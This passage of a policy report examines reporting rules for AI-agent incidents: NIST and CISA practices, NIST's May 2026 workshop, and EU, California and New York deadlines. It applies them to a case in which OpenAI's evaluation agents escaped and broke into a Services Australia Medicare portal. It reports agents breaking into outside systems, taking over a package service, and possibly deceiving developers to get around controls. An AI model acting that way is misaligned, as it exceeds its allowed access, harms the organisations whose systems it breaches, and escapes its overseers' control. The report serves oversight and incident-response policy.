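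NSA's announcement also describes control incidents a little differently from the guidance. In the announcement, they are significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, such as unauthorised network activity, removal of sensitive data and break-ins. In the guidance, a control incident may or may not affect anyone outside the developer. An agent that takes over its developer's own package service has therefore caused a control incident under the guidance, but a reader of the announcement might think nothing reportable had happened until the agent reached Hugging Face.

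The agencies list severity scores for incidents as future work, along with the use of AI systems to test the defences of critical systems. Until there is a common score, each developer decides what counts as "significant". One developer might class an agent's failed attempt to reach a health institute's data as routine, while another reports a similar attempt as a near-miss. A government that received reports from both couldn't tell whose agents behaved worse.

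### Do the practices serve victims?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The structure of the guidance partly supports this complaint, since seven of the ten practices concern what a developer does with its own agents, monitors and evidence, and only the eighth is mainly about the organisations an incident affects. All ten are voluntary, so a victim can't insist on any of them.

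In the agencies' defence, they wrote the guidance for developers, who can prevent harm to victims by stopping an agent early. The channel for outside reports and the practice of coordinating with victims also help them directly. Ordinary incident-response guidance already applies to a company whose server has been broken into, whether by a person or an agent. The victim's first steps are much the same in either case, as they were at Hugging Face.

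But ordinary guidance doesn't prepare a victim for an intruder that belongs to a reputable company with complete records of the attack. SANS asks whether a company's response plan covers a supplier's internal test breaking into the company's systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. The retailer from the earlier examples could usefully request the agent's full list of commands, the times and network addresses, every file it read or changed, and any credentials it obtained. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, but the voluntary practices don't guarantee that the next victim will get the same offer.

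### The May workshop and the update of SP 800-61

The practices came from work NIST began before the summer's incidents. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other groups attended its workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026, twelve days before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet indirectly. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, IR 8621, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

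The report examines gaps in preparedness and response, and the areas NIST lists for future work show where participants' concerns lay:

- monitoring and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among the developers, deployers and users of a model
- new resources to help model developers prepare

The Medicare case fits all four. OpenAI's monitoring missed the break-in, the news travelled slowly, and nobody had agreed beforehand whom a developer should contact at a foreign agency.

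NIST also plans to update its cybersecurity incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61 by Nelson and colleagues, which most US organisations would consult first. The current edition dates only from April 2025, but its definition of a cybersecurity incident does not clearly cover an agent making an unauthorised payment through an account it is allowed to use. Responders could therefore disagree about whether their incident plan applies.

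IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation by the US technology investor In-Q-Tel, says few organisations are prepared to respond when AI fails. In one IQT exercise, which involves no attacker, a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting faked videos is biased, after people have used it to assess a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The most urgent task is to tell everyone who relied on the result, and there is no server to isolate. Saul advises organisations to document beforehand how each system degrades and where apparently normal behaviour could mask a compromise. A team with such a record would at least know which past results to question.

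### Deadlines in law

Some laws do set deadlines. The table gives the main rules for AI developers as enacted and amended up to spring 2026, so a company with an ongoing incident should check for later changes.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Depends on the high-risk rules, which a provisional deal of May 2026 postponed |
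| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Applies since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The same kind of incident | First report in 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As under Article 55 | Voluntary, for companies that signed |
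| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar list of critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

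The EU's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the May deal delayed them until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The duty for general-purpose models was not postponed, and a company can show that it is meeting that duty by following the code. The code's deadlines, which are set in days, therefore have more influence than a purely voluntary promise, even though the law itself only requires these developers to report "without undue delay".

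New York also changed its law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments brought it much closer to California's. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) compares the EU code and US state laws with Chinese regulation and finds that governments are converging on frontier safety policies, in which developers commit to managing catastrophic risks. Reporting deadlines have converged less, and the same incident could require a report within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California.

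Victims in the United States may soon have their own reporting deadline. Once CISA finishes the detailed rules, the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require operators to report substantial incidents to the agency within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. In late September, Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that the rules were expected soon but that key details were still uncertain. Under the rules, a water company would have to report that an AI agent had broken in, but could do so only after detecting the break-in.

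### Which clock would have started?

Suppose that each of these deadlines had covered the Medicare break-in, and that the clock had started on 12 August, the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded it:

| Deadline | Report due | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 |
| 2 days | 14 August | 27 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

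Even the longest deadline would have required a report two weeks earlier. The choice between 24 hours and five days makes little difference here because OpenAI's delay was much longer than either.

It's doubtful that any of these deadlines applied. Most items on California's list of critical safety incidents require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had even reached personal data. One item requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at a statistics portal doesn't obviously qualify. New York's similar law wasn't yet in force.

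The EU code comes closest, because its five-day category includes cyberattacks. OpenAI could still argue that the breach wasn't serious enough, or that an internal model's attack on an Australian server fell outside EU rules. If the category applied, the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent has broken into, so OpenAI could have met every deadline without telling Services Australia about the breach.

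None of these laws' reporting deadlines could have started before OpenAI noticed the break-in. The laws use different words ("aware", "discovering", "reasonable belief"), but all of them depend on what the developer knows. The evidence was in OpenAI's records from June, but a record that nobody has read doesn't normally count as knowledge. New York's wording is the strictest because a developer can't wait for certainty once it has facts that support a reasonable belief. This would leave a company less room to delay after an ambiguous alert, but it wouldn't help if there were no alert.

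This discourages developers from searching their old records, because they may find incidents that they would have to report, which would be embarrassing. A developer that never looks has nothing to report and misses no deadline. There could be many undiscovered cases. Johnson writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026.

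A law could reduce the problem by requiring regular searches as well as prompt reports. If developers had to search their agents' records every 30 days and tell victims within 72 hours of a discovery, news of the Medicare break-in would have reached the agency's inbox within about 33 days, plus the time the search took. The search could take a long time, since OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The law would also have to specify how thorough a search must be, because otherwise a developer could comply with a quick search that finds nothing.
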